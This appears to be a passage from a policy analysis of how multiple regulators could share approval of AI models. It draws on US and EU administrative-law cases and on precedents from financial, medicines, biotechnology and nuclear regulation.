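The six-year time limit is now less of an obstacle. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the period starts when a rule injures the person suing, rather than when the agency publishes it. A new AI company could therefore challenge a precondition that older companies had been subject to for a decade.

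More recent disputes concern enforcement. In 2025 the Third Circuit ruled against the Department of Labor's use of in-house judges in a case about farm workers' visas. According to Bloomberg Government's *Third Circuit Deals Blow to Labor Judges in Farmworker Case*, the court found that labour-certification rules mainly protect American wages and conditions and don't directly address who may enter the country. A trial judge in Washington upheld the use of the same kind of judges in H-2B cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Court Tosses Labor Judge Challenge in Seasonal Visa Case* (2025). The Supreme Court (2026) agreed in April to decide whether the department may hear claims for money against employers of farm workers, but that case is unlikely to determine whether one department's refusal can bind another.

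The litigation also showed how one agency's legal defeat can stop another from acting. In March 2015 a federal judge in Florida blocked the rules under which the Department of Labor issued certificates. Homeland Security still required a certificate, but nobody could issue one. The Tenth Circuit recounts that this effectively shut down the H-2B programme until the departments issued joint rules at the end of April. A legal defeat for a central AI authority could similarly leave every sectoral regulator waiting for an approval that nobody can issue. A statute could prevent this by suspending the approval requirement whenever the central authority loses the power to decide.

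### Private bodies with a deciding role

Some proposals would give independent verification organisations part of the approval work. An agency cannot delegate its decisions to them without permission from Congress, and the Constitution limits what Congress can let private bodies decide.

The Supreme Court considered that limit in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided six to three on June 27, 2025. The FCC runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, for example in rural areas. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's needs each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set how much telecommunications companies must pay. One question was whether giving the company these responsibilities violated the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress and agencies can give government power away (brief of the SHLB Coalition, a group representing schools, libraries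 and health providers, 2025). The Court found no violation, because the company advises and the FCC decides. A Fifth Circuit panel had earlier taken the same view, explaining that private entities may have a role if they "function subordinately to" the agency (quoted in Next TV's *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds FCC Broadband Subsidy Process*).

Under the FCC's rules, the quarterly figures count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, and the Court still upheld the arrangement. Approval by silence therefore does not always make such an arrangement unlawful, at least when the agency can revise the private body's work before it takes effect. It would be risky to infer much more from the ruling. The company forecasts the costs of a programme whose terms the FCC has already set. An organisation that judges whether a model is too dangerous to release would have far more discretion.

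Another of the D.C. Circuit's examples is closer to the verification of AI models. A federal board that certified pension actuaries let applicants choose between its own exam and one set by a recognised private society. An earlier ruling had accepted this because the board supervised the whole process. A central AI authority could likewise let developers choose between its own evaluation and one by a licensed verifier, if the authority approved the tests and could overrule the result. The law would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if a verifier could refuse a model and no public body could reconsider that decision.

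### Approvers whom the president can dismiss

Dividing approval among several agencies protects less if one person controls them all. The Supreme Court made such control easier on June 29, 2026, when it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on which Congress had relied when it set up many independent agencies. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the president can now dismiss at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The dissenting justices warned that the ruling would expose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, among others (DLA Piper, 2026).

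This weakens the case for a second veto, which is most useful when regulators make mistakes independently. A president who wants a model on the market could dismiss the heads of both the central AI authority and the banking supervisor if they refused to approve it. Both agencies could then wrongly approve the model, even if they used different tests and data. Even after the ruling, two agencies would catch more technical errors than one and may be harder to pressure unnoticed.

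The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continued. Jones Day (2026) attributes the exception to the long tradition of independent monetary policy. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to give Cook a chance to argue her case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a serious tension between the two decisions. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked, as quoted by Talking Points Memo.

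Congress would take a risk if it tried to use this exception by giving the Federal Reserve a veto over frontier models with effects across the economy. A court might refuse to extend the exception to the new power, and the attempt could invite a wider attack on the Federal Reserve's independence. Jones Day notes that several justices said the Court had left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors keep their protection. Under *Slaughter*, enforcing a congressional mandate against private parties is executive power, and forbidding a company to release a model fits that description far better than setting interest rates does.

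### Delegation in the European Union

European law has its own rule that limits the decisions an institution can delegate to outside bodies, set out in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left two private bodies to run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment under the scheme, and the Court of Justice annulled it. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers that it could supervise strictly against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that would let the recipient make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility along with the power.

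More than fifty years later, the United Kingdom tried to use this rule against the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). An EU regulation let ESMA restrict short selling, a way of profiting when a share price falls. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Court of Justice upheld the power. ESMA could use it only against a threat to markets or financial stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board first, and any measure expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it. ESMA still had some discretion, but courts could check whether it had kept within these limits.

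The 2014 judgment shows that an EU body can overrule national regulators to protect the wider financial system. A law could give an EU agency a similar emergency power over AI models. But the judgment probably does not support a general power to approve models according to their effect on the economy, which would involve much more discretion than a three-month ban on certain trades. The *Meroni* limits would matter less if the European Commission made the decision itself, since it would not be delegating to a separate agency.

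### Which court reviews a shared decision

If one authority prepares a decision and another takes it, a company needs to know whose work it can challenge, and in which court. The Court of Justice answered this in *Berlusconi and Fininvest* (case C-219/17) in December 2018. The Bank of Italy had prepared a proposal on whether Fininvest, Silvio Berlusconi's holding company, could hold a large stake in a bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) made the final decision and refused permission. Berlusconi and Fininvest went to an Italian court to challenge the Bank of Italy's part in the process.

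The Court of Justice held that the Italian court could not review the Bank of Italy's proposal. The proposal did not bind the ECB, which had the final say, so only the EU courts had jurisdiction. Those courts would have to check whether any mistake by the Bank of Italy had made the ECB's decision unlawful. Giving them sole jurisdiction spares a company from conflicting judgments about the same file.

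The answer changes if the earlier decision is binding. In *Oleificio Borelli v Commission* (1992), the Italian region of Liguria gave an unfavourable opinion on an olive-oil company's application for European funding, which prevented the Commission from approving the application. The Court of Justice held that the company had to challenge the opinion in the Italian courts, and that those courts had to hear the case. Liguria was in much the same position as the American Department of Labor when it refuses a certificate.

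For a European AI model, the right court would depend on whether a national regulator's finding binds the EU body. If it doesn't, a developer should challenge the EU decision and raise the regulator's mistakes in that case. If it does, the developer must challenge the finding in the national courts, because the EU courts may be unable to help. A mixed procedure in which some findings bind and others don't could require two lawsuits. Legislation that clearly states which findings bind would save a lot of time.

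### Three ways to create a precondition for AI

No court appears to have ruled on a chain of approvals for AI models, so everything in this part is inferred from the cases above.

The safest route is for Congress itself to bar the device regulator from clearing a hospital's AI model until the central AI authority has approved it, because subdelegation is then no longer an issue. Congress did this for the agricultural counterpart of the H-2B visa, where the statute requires a labour certificate, and for water certification, where a state's refusal can block a federal licence. Congress would still have to give the authority a standard to apply, and it might not be able to protect the authority's head from dismissal. It should also specify whether the device regulator may reopen the authority's findings and how a developer can appeal a refusal. The H-2B litigation lasted so long partly because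 Congress used the word "consultation" without defining it.

The device regulator would be in a weaker legal position if it added the precondition by rule. Much would depend on what its statute requires it to decide. A finding that a model resists manipulation is reasonably connected to whether a diagnostic tool is safe. But if the central authority also decided whether the tool was safe for patients, the regulator would have delegated its main responsibility. A banking supervisor with broad discretion over risky practices might have more freedom to require an approved model than a regulator whose statute contains a short list of criteria.

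The device regulator would find it harder to defend an economic precondition, such as refusing to clear any diagnostic model until the Department of Labor had certified that the model would not harm radiologists' wages. The H-2B statute makes the availability of American workers a relevant question, but a statute about the safety and effectiveness of medical devices gives the regulator no similar reason to consider wages. The Fourth Circuit similarly suggested that Homeland Security probably could not choose the Fish and Wildlife Service to advise it on the labour market.

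The regulator could reduce the legal risk by copying the H-2B system as it was before 2008. It would normally require the central authority's approval but let a refused developer submit its own evidence and ask for an exception. Even the Tenth Circuit would probably accept this if the regulator actually considered the evidence. However, the regulator would need staff who can judge disputes about AI testing, which is the expertise it hoped to get from the central authority. In practice, it might seldom disagree with the central authority, because formal advice can be hard to reject. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court found that wildlife officials' opinions, though technically advisory, had a "powerful coercive effect" on other agencies.

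The president could also impose the precondition by executive order, but an order that forbids developers to release a model without approval would need a basis in the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) because neither authorized it. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by making developers' participation voluntary.

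An order addressed to the agencies is easier to justify. The president could tell the device regulator to consult the central AI authority and, after *Slaughter*, has more power over the head of an independent agency who resists. But the power to dismiss an official does not give that official any more legal authority. If the regulator refused a model only because the president had made another agency's approval compulsory, a court would still ask whether the regulator's own statute permits refusal on that ground. If the regulator could not lawfully adopt a precondition by rule, a court would probably also reject it when imposed by presidential order. A president could also revoke the order, unlike a statute.

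## Evidence from financial regulation

Bank regulation has long had separate bodies for individual banks and for the financial system as a whole. According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), microprudential regulation covers day-to-day matters at individual firms, such as risk management, consumer protection and fraud, while macroprudential regulation covers the stability of the whole system over years or decades.

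An action that helps one bank can harm the banking system. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and its supervisor expects capital to be at least 5% of assets. A loss of 1 leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 4. It sells assets worth 19 and repays debt, which brings the ratio back to 5% (4 out of 80). But if every bank does this at once, prices fall. A 2% fall costs the bank nearly 2 more, and its ratio ends up at about 2.6%, below the 4% it had before the sale. A supervisor responsible only for that bank would have no reason to object to the sale.

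### The United Kingdom: a shared licence and a committee that licenses nobody

A UK government memorandum traces the current British system to failings that the financial crisis exposed. The Financial Services Act 2012 created three bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, checks that banks are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also at the Bank, is responsible for macroprudential regulation.

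A company that wants to open a bank in the UK applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Under the *Giving permission* section of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA may grant a licence only "with the consent of the FCA", the Financial Conduct Authority. The FCA can consent on the condition that the PRA words the licence a certain way, for example to leave out a risky product. The PRA can refuse a licence without the FCA's consent, so either regulator can keep a bank from opening.

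Both regulators work to the same deadline. *Determination of applications*, another section of that Act, gives the PRA six months to decide on a complete application and 12 months on an incomplete one, and the FCA must decide on its consent within the same period. The period starts when either regulator receives the application, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Authorisations Performance Report* (2026). A bank therefore doesn't have to wait six months for the PRA and then another six for the FCA. A similar rule would work for a central AI authority that needs a second body's consent.

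The provision on deadlines does not treat a regulator's silence as a decision, so if the regulators are late, the applicant still has no licence and cannot open. Some firms have complained about this. In the consultation behind HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy* (2026), several respondents asked for shorter time limits on particular applications or for "true deadlines, rather than targets".

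HM Treasury plans to cut the deadlines for licensing decisions from 6 and 12 months to 4 and 10 months. It reports that 97% of responses supported shorter deadlines, but 36 of the 43 responses came from trade bodies and financial firms, which have an interest in faster licences. One respondent objected that regulators would put speed ahead of thoroughness.

The government has put the change into a bill. A minister told the Lords that the bill would also create provisional licences, which would let new firms begin limited business while they apply for full authorisation (Parallel Parliament). The Lords finished the committee stage on July 8, 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). An AI law could similarly allow a small API release during a review, but not the release of weights.

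The PRA also has a veto over the FCA. It can order the FCA not to use a power if it believes that doing so could threaten the financial system, cause a bank to fail in a way that harms the system, or interrupt core services. The *Financial Services Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* (2012) confirm that Parliament intended a veto. This veto protects the system from overly abrupt regulatory action. AI regulators may eventually need something similar. If most hospitals relied on one model, an order to switch it off overnight could hurt more patients than the flaw that prompted the order.

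The FPC has no part in licensing. The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives it two ways to influence the other regulators:

- It can make a recommendation to the PRA or FCA. If it chooses, it can require the regulator either to comply or to explain in writing why it hasn't.
- It can give a binding direction, but only to apply a type of measure that the Treasury has prescribed beforehand. Better Regulation reproduces the note to one such order, which let the FPC limit the proportion of new buy-to-let mortgages that are large compared with the value of the property.

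The FPC can't use either power against a named firm. Under *Directions to FCA or PRA requiring macro-prudential measures*, a section of the same Act, a direction may cover all regulated firms or a class of them, but "may not relate to a specified regulated person". The FPC also can't set a method or deadline for the regulator to carry out a direction, or tell it to act outside its legal powers.

This arrangement can handle the case of the forty banks that all use one AI model for lending. A committee like the FPC could limit the share of new loans that banks decide with a model many other banks also use, if the Treasury prescribed such a measure. The banking supervisor would apply the limit to each bank. The committee wouldn't have to decide whether the model was acceptable, and it could tighten the limit as more banks adopted the model.

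### The euro area: national preparation and a European decision

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) grants all banking licences, including those for small banks. The licensing procedure comes from the 2013 regulation that set up the Single Supervisory Mechanism, through which the ECB and national authorities jointly supervise banks.

A company applies for a banking licence to the authority in its own country, which checks whether it meets the conditions in national law. If it doesn't, the national authority refuses the application and the ECB never decides on it. Otherwise, the national authority sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence. The ECB may object only if the company fails to meet conditions in EU law, and must give its reasons in writing.

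The ECB has ten working days to object to the national authority's draft and can extend this once by another ten. If it does nothing, the law treats the draft as adopted. The procedure should normally take no more than six months from a complete application, with an outer limit of 12 months from the original application. A separate ECB regulation requires the national authority to send its draft at least 20 working days before its own deadline, which leaves time for the ECB's extended period.

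Here a regulator's silence can count as approval only after another regulator has examined the bank and recommended a licence. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release a model that no government reviewer had finished examining. The difference can be large. In the earlier invented example, each reviewer passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2. Suppose the reviewer with the silence rule also misses a quarter of its deadlines. If it is the only reviewer, it lets through on average 10 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 4 of ten unsafe models. If a first reviewer must already have approved them, the average falls to 0.8.

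This arrangement works only if the national authority's review is thorough, because the ECB cannot repeat it in ten days. In practice the ECB can start earlier, since the national authority must notify it when an application arrives. A central AI authority with a short objection period would need the same early notice, as well as access to the model.

EU law treats silence differently when someone wants to buy a large stake in a bank, the kind of decision at issue in the Fininvest case. The authorities have 60 working days from a complete notification to respond, with limited pauses for more information. If they don't respond in that time, the purchase is treated as approved.

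The ECB and national authorities also share macroprudential powers. A national authority can require banks to hold extra capital when risks build up. The ECB can raise that requirement but can't reduce it. If a central AI authority and a medical regulator shared power over safeguards like this, the stricter requirement would always apply, and neither could weaken the other's protections, even if they were excessive.

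### The United States: three agreements in one weekend

American bank supervision is more fragmented. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Comptroller of the Currency share federal supervision, and states supervise banks too. Marriner Eccles, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1930s and 1940s, wanted it to be the only federal supervisor, according to American Affairs, but the division survived.

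The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the solution that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with larger deposits may lose money. The systemic-risk exception, which Congress created in 1991, allows a more expensive rescue if the normal solution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend the rescue. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president, so the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury can each block it.

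The government used the exception in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, March 10. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit, and officials feared that customers of other banks would also rush to withdraw their money. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday, March 12. That same day, both boards voted unanimously for the exception, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it for the two banks, and the government announced that all their depositors would have their money on Monday.

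Three vetoes therefore need not take months. The statute already specified who must agree and on what question, and the agencies already had staff working on the crisis. They also shared a strong reason to approve, since refusing could have spread the panic. Regulators have no such reason to hurry when a developer asks to release a new model. The decision also lifted a restriction on the government's own rescue, rather than letting a company begin something risky.

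The reviews that followed were much more critical of the supervision before that weekend. The Federal Reserve's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, found that supervisors had noticed problems at Silicon Valley Bank but had not made it fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A preliminary review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also found that regulators had been too slow to escalate their concerns. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, writes that after three of the largest bank failures in American history, nearly everyone, including the banking agencies, put considerable blame on supervision.

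Silicon Valley Bank failed even though both California and the Federal Reserve supervised it. The two had examined the bank together and knew about many of the same problems, and California's regulator later admitted that it, too, had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. The case shows that two supervisors can make the same mistake, but it is weak evidence against dividing authority in general, because nobody counts the bank failures that a second supervisor prevents.

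Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse also faulted the Federal Reserve for applying lighter rules to banks of that size and not expecting the failure of one to endanger the financial system. Regulators that exempt AI models below a compute threshold would similarly need a way to bring an exempt model under stricter rules before a crisis.

The FDIC estimated that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors cost $16.3 billion, which it recovered through a special charge on other banks. In 2010, after earlier uses of the exception, GAO had warned of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect someone else to bear the losses.

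The United States also has an economy-wide body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision. The council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, did this to the insurer MetLife. After MetLife sued, a federal judge struck down the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. A systemic-risk committee that acted against one AI developer could expect a similar lawsuit.

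### Proposals to copy financial regulation for AI

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "technoprudential" approach to AI, modeled on the international institutions that watch for threats to financial stability, such as the Financial Stability Board. They wanted a Geotechnology Stability Board to bring together national regulators and standard-setting bodies, so that governments could prevent AI crises or respond to them jointly.

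The Financial Stability Board cannot license banks or impose binding rules on its members. A similar body for AI could share warnings about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but stopping a dangerous release would still be up to a national regulator.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system that borrows from the supervision of individual banks. The law would forbid activities such as training a model above a compute threshold unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

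Supervision would give regulators some control over developers' internal use of AI, which approval at release misses. Wills expects supervisors to observe this use and to learn about new capabilities before the public does. Like the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, supervision applies to the company, and supervisors can ask questions without waiting for an application.

An essay by Bennett adds that supervision should be continuous and that each large company should have its own team. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank groups. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, so teams of that size would total 45 to 120 people. A government could afford this, but it would have difficulty finding enough people with the right technical skills.

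The main weakness of supervision is that supervisors may have information and fail to act on it, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, especially when the companies pay much higher salaries, and that broad discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation is adequate, and argues that frontier AI meets this test.

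Banking has produced several remedies for regulatory capture. Bennett quotes a list from Wills that includes moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and giving several agencies overlapping responsibility. A plan in Lawfare starts from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, and would let a government agency veto an industry body's actions.

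Adding AI supervisors could also create disputes with existing regulators. The ECB already examines banks' use of AI when it checks the risks of their internal models. *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* reported fears that financial supervisors and the new AI regulators would fight over jurisdiction. Under the British solution, in which one body leads and the other must consent by the same deadline, a bank would at least know who decides.

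### Could an economic authority veto a model?

An economic veto would let a finance ministry, central bank or labour department forbid the training or use of a model because of its economic effects, such as replacing too many workers. Bremmer and Suleyman don't propose one, and Wills's plan would give its powers to a supervisor of AI developers. Bennett doubts that supervisors could deal with automation at all and thinks legislators need to make the decisions about it.

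Wills comes closest to supporting delays to protect jobs when he suggests that supervisors could help sequence deployment, so that safety-critical institutions have time to adapt before a new capability becomes widely available. That could justify a delay because of effects outside the developer's own business, but a power to protect jobs would go much further than giving institutions time to protect themselves. Labour certification for visas already makes some approvals depend on the job market, but only for individual employers' requests for foreign workers.

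Vetoing one model would also be a poor way to protect jobs. Suppose five companies sell models that can do the same accounting work. If the labour department blocks one, customers can buy any of the other four, and few accountants keep their jobs. Blocking all five would prevent the job losses, but it would also keep the models from hospitals and laboratories that want them for other work. Limiting how fast employers may automate certain tasks would fit the aim better, much as the FPC limits a type of mortgage without refusing to license a bank. Such a limit would still be hard to enforce, and a legislature would have to decide whether protecting the jobs was worth the lost output.

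Apart from the US Treasury's part in federal reviews of frontier models, economic authorities influence AI mainly through the financial firms they regulate. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can study the risks and recommend that the Prudential Regulation Authority or the Financial Conduct Authority act. The Bank of England Act also lets the committee make recommendations to anyone else, which could include an AI developer or a central AI authority, but those recipients would have no duty to comply or explain why they had not.

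British law gives regulators a stronger tool for overseeing companies that supply banks. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten financial stability. The financial regulators can then make rules for those services and, if the supplier breaks them, restrict or prohibit its work for financial firms. The Treasury could designate an AI developer, but the regulators' powers would cover only its work for financial firms, so they could not keep its model out of hospitals.

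### How far the comparison with banking goes

Banks report their loans, deposits and capital in money, so a regulator can add up the figures across the system and set a numerical limit. Bennett notes that finance also has widely accepted measures of risk, while researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the safety of a frontier model. A committee can limit large mortgages because it is easy to compare a loan with the price of a house, but it would have more trouble limiting "dangerous autonomy".

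Financial crises are hard to predict, and they are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43, so macroprudential bodies have few chances to learn whether their decisions were right. Each crisis has much in common with earlier ones, such as too much borrowing, but differs in the details that regulators would need to prevent it. Regulators may also lack current information. Before 2008, data were scattered among so many authorities that nobody had an overview of the market in complex mortgage-related securities. An AI committee would have even less history to work with, and it would depend on sectoral regulators to tell it which firms use which models.

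The rule against singling out a firm would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Britain has enough banks that a limit on a class of them is usually different from an order to one bank. If only three to six companies build frontier models, a limit on "models above a certain capability" might apply to a single product. Lawmakers could preserve the distinction by leaving decisions about the models themselves to the central AI authority and having the economy-wide authority limit how customers use them, since there are thousands of customers.

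Financial regulation also sometimes combines the two kinds of decision. American law requires regulators to consider the risk to financial stability when they decide whether two banks may merge. A legislature could similarly require a central AI authority to consider economy-wide effects in each approval and to consult the central bank about them. This would avoid adding another veto, but the authority's staff may have little training in the economic judgements they would have to make.

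Governments also have better ways to limit the damage when they misjudge a bank than when they misjudge an AI model. They can close the bank, sell its assets and pay its depositors, as the United States did in 2023. The ECB's ten-day silence rule may be tolerable for a bank that supervisors can later close, but it would be much riskier for the publication of model weights, which is irreversible.

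## Evidence from medicines, biotechnology, reactors and dams

Many physical products also need a decision from more than one public body. Regulators of medicines, engineered organisms, nuclear reactors and dams have arranged those decisions in quite different ways, and official records often show how long each decision took.

### Medicines: a licence, then a decision on payment

To sell a new medicine in the UK, a company needs a licence from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which judges whether the medicine is safe and effective. A second public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), decides whether the benefits to patients justify the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE can't take a medicine off the market, but if it rejects one, the company loses most of its likely customers.

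This arrangement gives an economic body a say over the product but no veto. A government could do the same for AI by refusing to pay for a diagnostic model in public hospitals while leaving private hospitals free to buy it. But NICE has influence because the NHS buys most of the country's medicines. A similar body would have little influence over the AI that private companies buy to automate office work.

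NICE's decision used to come 90 days after the licence, according to its *Same time decisions on licensing and value*. On April 1, 2026, the MHRA and NICE opened an optional "aligned pathway" to close this gap. The official guidance, *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway* (2026), says medicines will reach patients three to six months sooner. Closing a 90-day gap would account for only the low end of that range.

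A company that wants to use the pathway registers its medicine in a national database at least three years before it expects a licence. It sends NICE its evidence about seven months before it expects the licence, which can mean applying to NICE before applying to the MHRA. NICE's committee meets and may publish draft guidance while the MHRA is still reviewing the medicine. The draft must state that the final recommendation depends on the licence, and NICE publishes the final guidance when the MHRA grants the licence. NICE can therefore do nearly all of its work before the medicine is licensed.

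The pathway has produced few results so far. The government's announcement, *Patients to get new medicines up to six months sooner*, reported that 27 companies had signed up early, and Pharmacally's *MHRA and NICE Launch Aligned Pathway to Speed Access to New Medicines* gave June 2026 as the expected date for the first guidance. In an October 1 update, NICE reported that it had scheduled 90 topics, but no medicine had yet completed the pathway, so the promised time saving is still a forecast.

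NICE's best example so far is the heart drug aficamten, which was outside the pathway. NICE recommended it on July 30, 2026, at the same time as the MHRA approved it (Marshall, 2026, *NICE recommends heart drug aficamten with simultaneous MHRA approval*). NICE says closer cooperation with the MHRA saved two weeks compared with its standard process. This is the agency's own account of one drug, but it suggests that sharing information can help even without formally changing the order of decisions. It also suggests that the usual gap is not 90 days for every drug.

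The two bodies have also combined the scientific advice they give companies before the main trials. A company now fills in one form, attends one meeting, gets one report and pays one fee, which is about 25% lower than before. NICE had started only three of these joint advice projects by October.

NICE and NHS England are also testing a two-stage review. NICE's *Piloting SMART* describes a short first assessment for some promising medicines, followed by a full evaluation once the NHS has more evidence from their use. The aim is to cut patients' wait for these medicines from around a year to as little as six months. An economic authority could review AI in the same two stages.

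The aligned pathway would be harder to copy for AI. A drug company can often predict its licence date years ahead, and the drug stays the same while both bodies examine it. Few AI developers could register a model three years before release, and retraining may change the model during the review.

### Biotechnology: one technology, three agencies

In June 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Genetic engineering had uses in medicine, farming and industry. The government divided its products among three existing agencies, under laws they already applied, instead of asking Congress for a new regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides and many engineered microbes, and the Department of Agriculture took organisms that might harm plants.

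Some products fell under more than one agency. If a company engineered corn to produce its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture looked at the risk to other plants, the EPA at the insecticide and the FDA at the corn as food. Other products did not clearly fall under any agency.

One of these was a mosquito engineered by the British company Oxitec. The males pass on a gene that kills their offspring, so releasing them would shrink the local population. The FDA at first treated the inserted DNA as an animal drug. In August 2016, it concluded that a trial in the Florida Keys would have no significant effect on the environment. In October 2017, it published guidance that moved oversight of mosquitoes meant to reduce wild populations to the EPA, which regulates them as pesticides. Oxitec then applied to the EPA with a newer strain and got an experimental permit in May 2020. Florida's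 regulators and the local mosquito-control board also had to agree, and the first releases took place in April 2021.

Almost five years passed between the FDA's environmental finding and the first release. The change of agency was one reason for the delay, but residents near the first proposed site had also voted against the trial, and Oxitec had switched strains. Even so, three decades after the framework divided biotechnology among agencies, the government was still deciding whether an engineered mosquito was a drug or a pesticide. A general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions could raise the same kind of dispute. A law that divides AI by use should therefore name someone to assign doubtful cases by a deadline.

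A product approved for one use can also end up in another, as happened with StarLink corn. In 1998, the EPA approved the corn for animal feed but not for human food, because it could not rule out that the corn's insecticidal protein would cause allergies. In September 2000, campaigners who had paid for laboratory tests announced that they had found StarLink in taco shells. Companies recalled more than 300 food products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them, but the EPA stopped approving such crops for feed alone.

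When a regulator refuses approval only for its own sector, the refusal works only if someone can keep the approved and refused uses apart. In this case, farmers and grain elevators failed to separate two kinds of corn. Keeping a chatbot out of medicine would be even harder, because a doctor can type a patient's symptoms into a version that regulators have cleared only for office work.

Later governments revised the framework without merging the agencies' powers. In 1992, the government told the agencies to focus on a product's risks rather than on whether it had been engineered. In January 2017, it updated the framework to explain which agency handled which kinds of product. The Department of Agriculture exempted some plants with simple genetic changes in 2020, but a federal court in California struck down that rule in December 2024. The division of powers has lasted, but this is weak evidence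 that it works well, because replacing it would require Congress to take powers away from established agencies.

### Reactors: what an early approval settles

Under the older American system, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor gets a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary design. Once construction is well advanced, it applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an operating licence. The company could therefore spend billions on a plant that it never runs.

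The local county had no formal veto over the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, but it held up the operating licence for years by refusing to take part in evacuation planning. The NRC required an emergency plan, which was very hard to produce without the county's cooperation. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with New York State to close the plant. Shoreham had cost roughly $6 billion and never entered commercial service.

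In 1989, the NRC adopted rules for a combined licence, which permits both construction and, on certain conditions, operation. A company can also get approval for a site or a standard design before it applies for the licence. The combined licence lists the tests and inspections that the finished plant must pass before the company may load fuel. At that stage, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has failed or will fail one of these, and that this would affect safety. The NRC can still reopen an approved design if it must do so to protect public health and safety.

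The first combined licences went to two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owner applied in March 2008, and the NRC issued the licences just under four years later, in February 2012. The first reactor got the NRC's permission to load fuel in August 2022 and began commercial operation in July 2023, more than eleven years after it was licensed. The combined licence prevented a repeat of Shoreham but did not make the reactor quick to build. It also tied the owner to a detailed design, so the owner had to ask the NRC for many amendments during construction.

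In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency can assess a reactor design together before a company chooses a site. They work to a joint timetable, but each publishes its own conclusion. The assessment of the French-designed EPR began in 2007, and both regulators accepted the design in December 2012. The assessment of the Chinese-designed HPR1000 ran from January 2017 to February 2022. Acceptance doesn't permit construction, and nobody has built an HPR1000 in Britain.

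| Route | Settled early | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Older US route | Site and preliminary design | Final design and permission to operate |
| US combined licence | Site, design and the tests for operation | Whether the plant passes the tests, and new safety problems |
| UK design assessment | Most of the generic design | Site, operator and permission to build |

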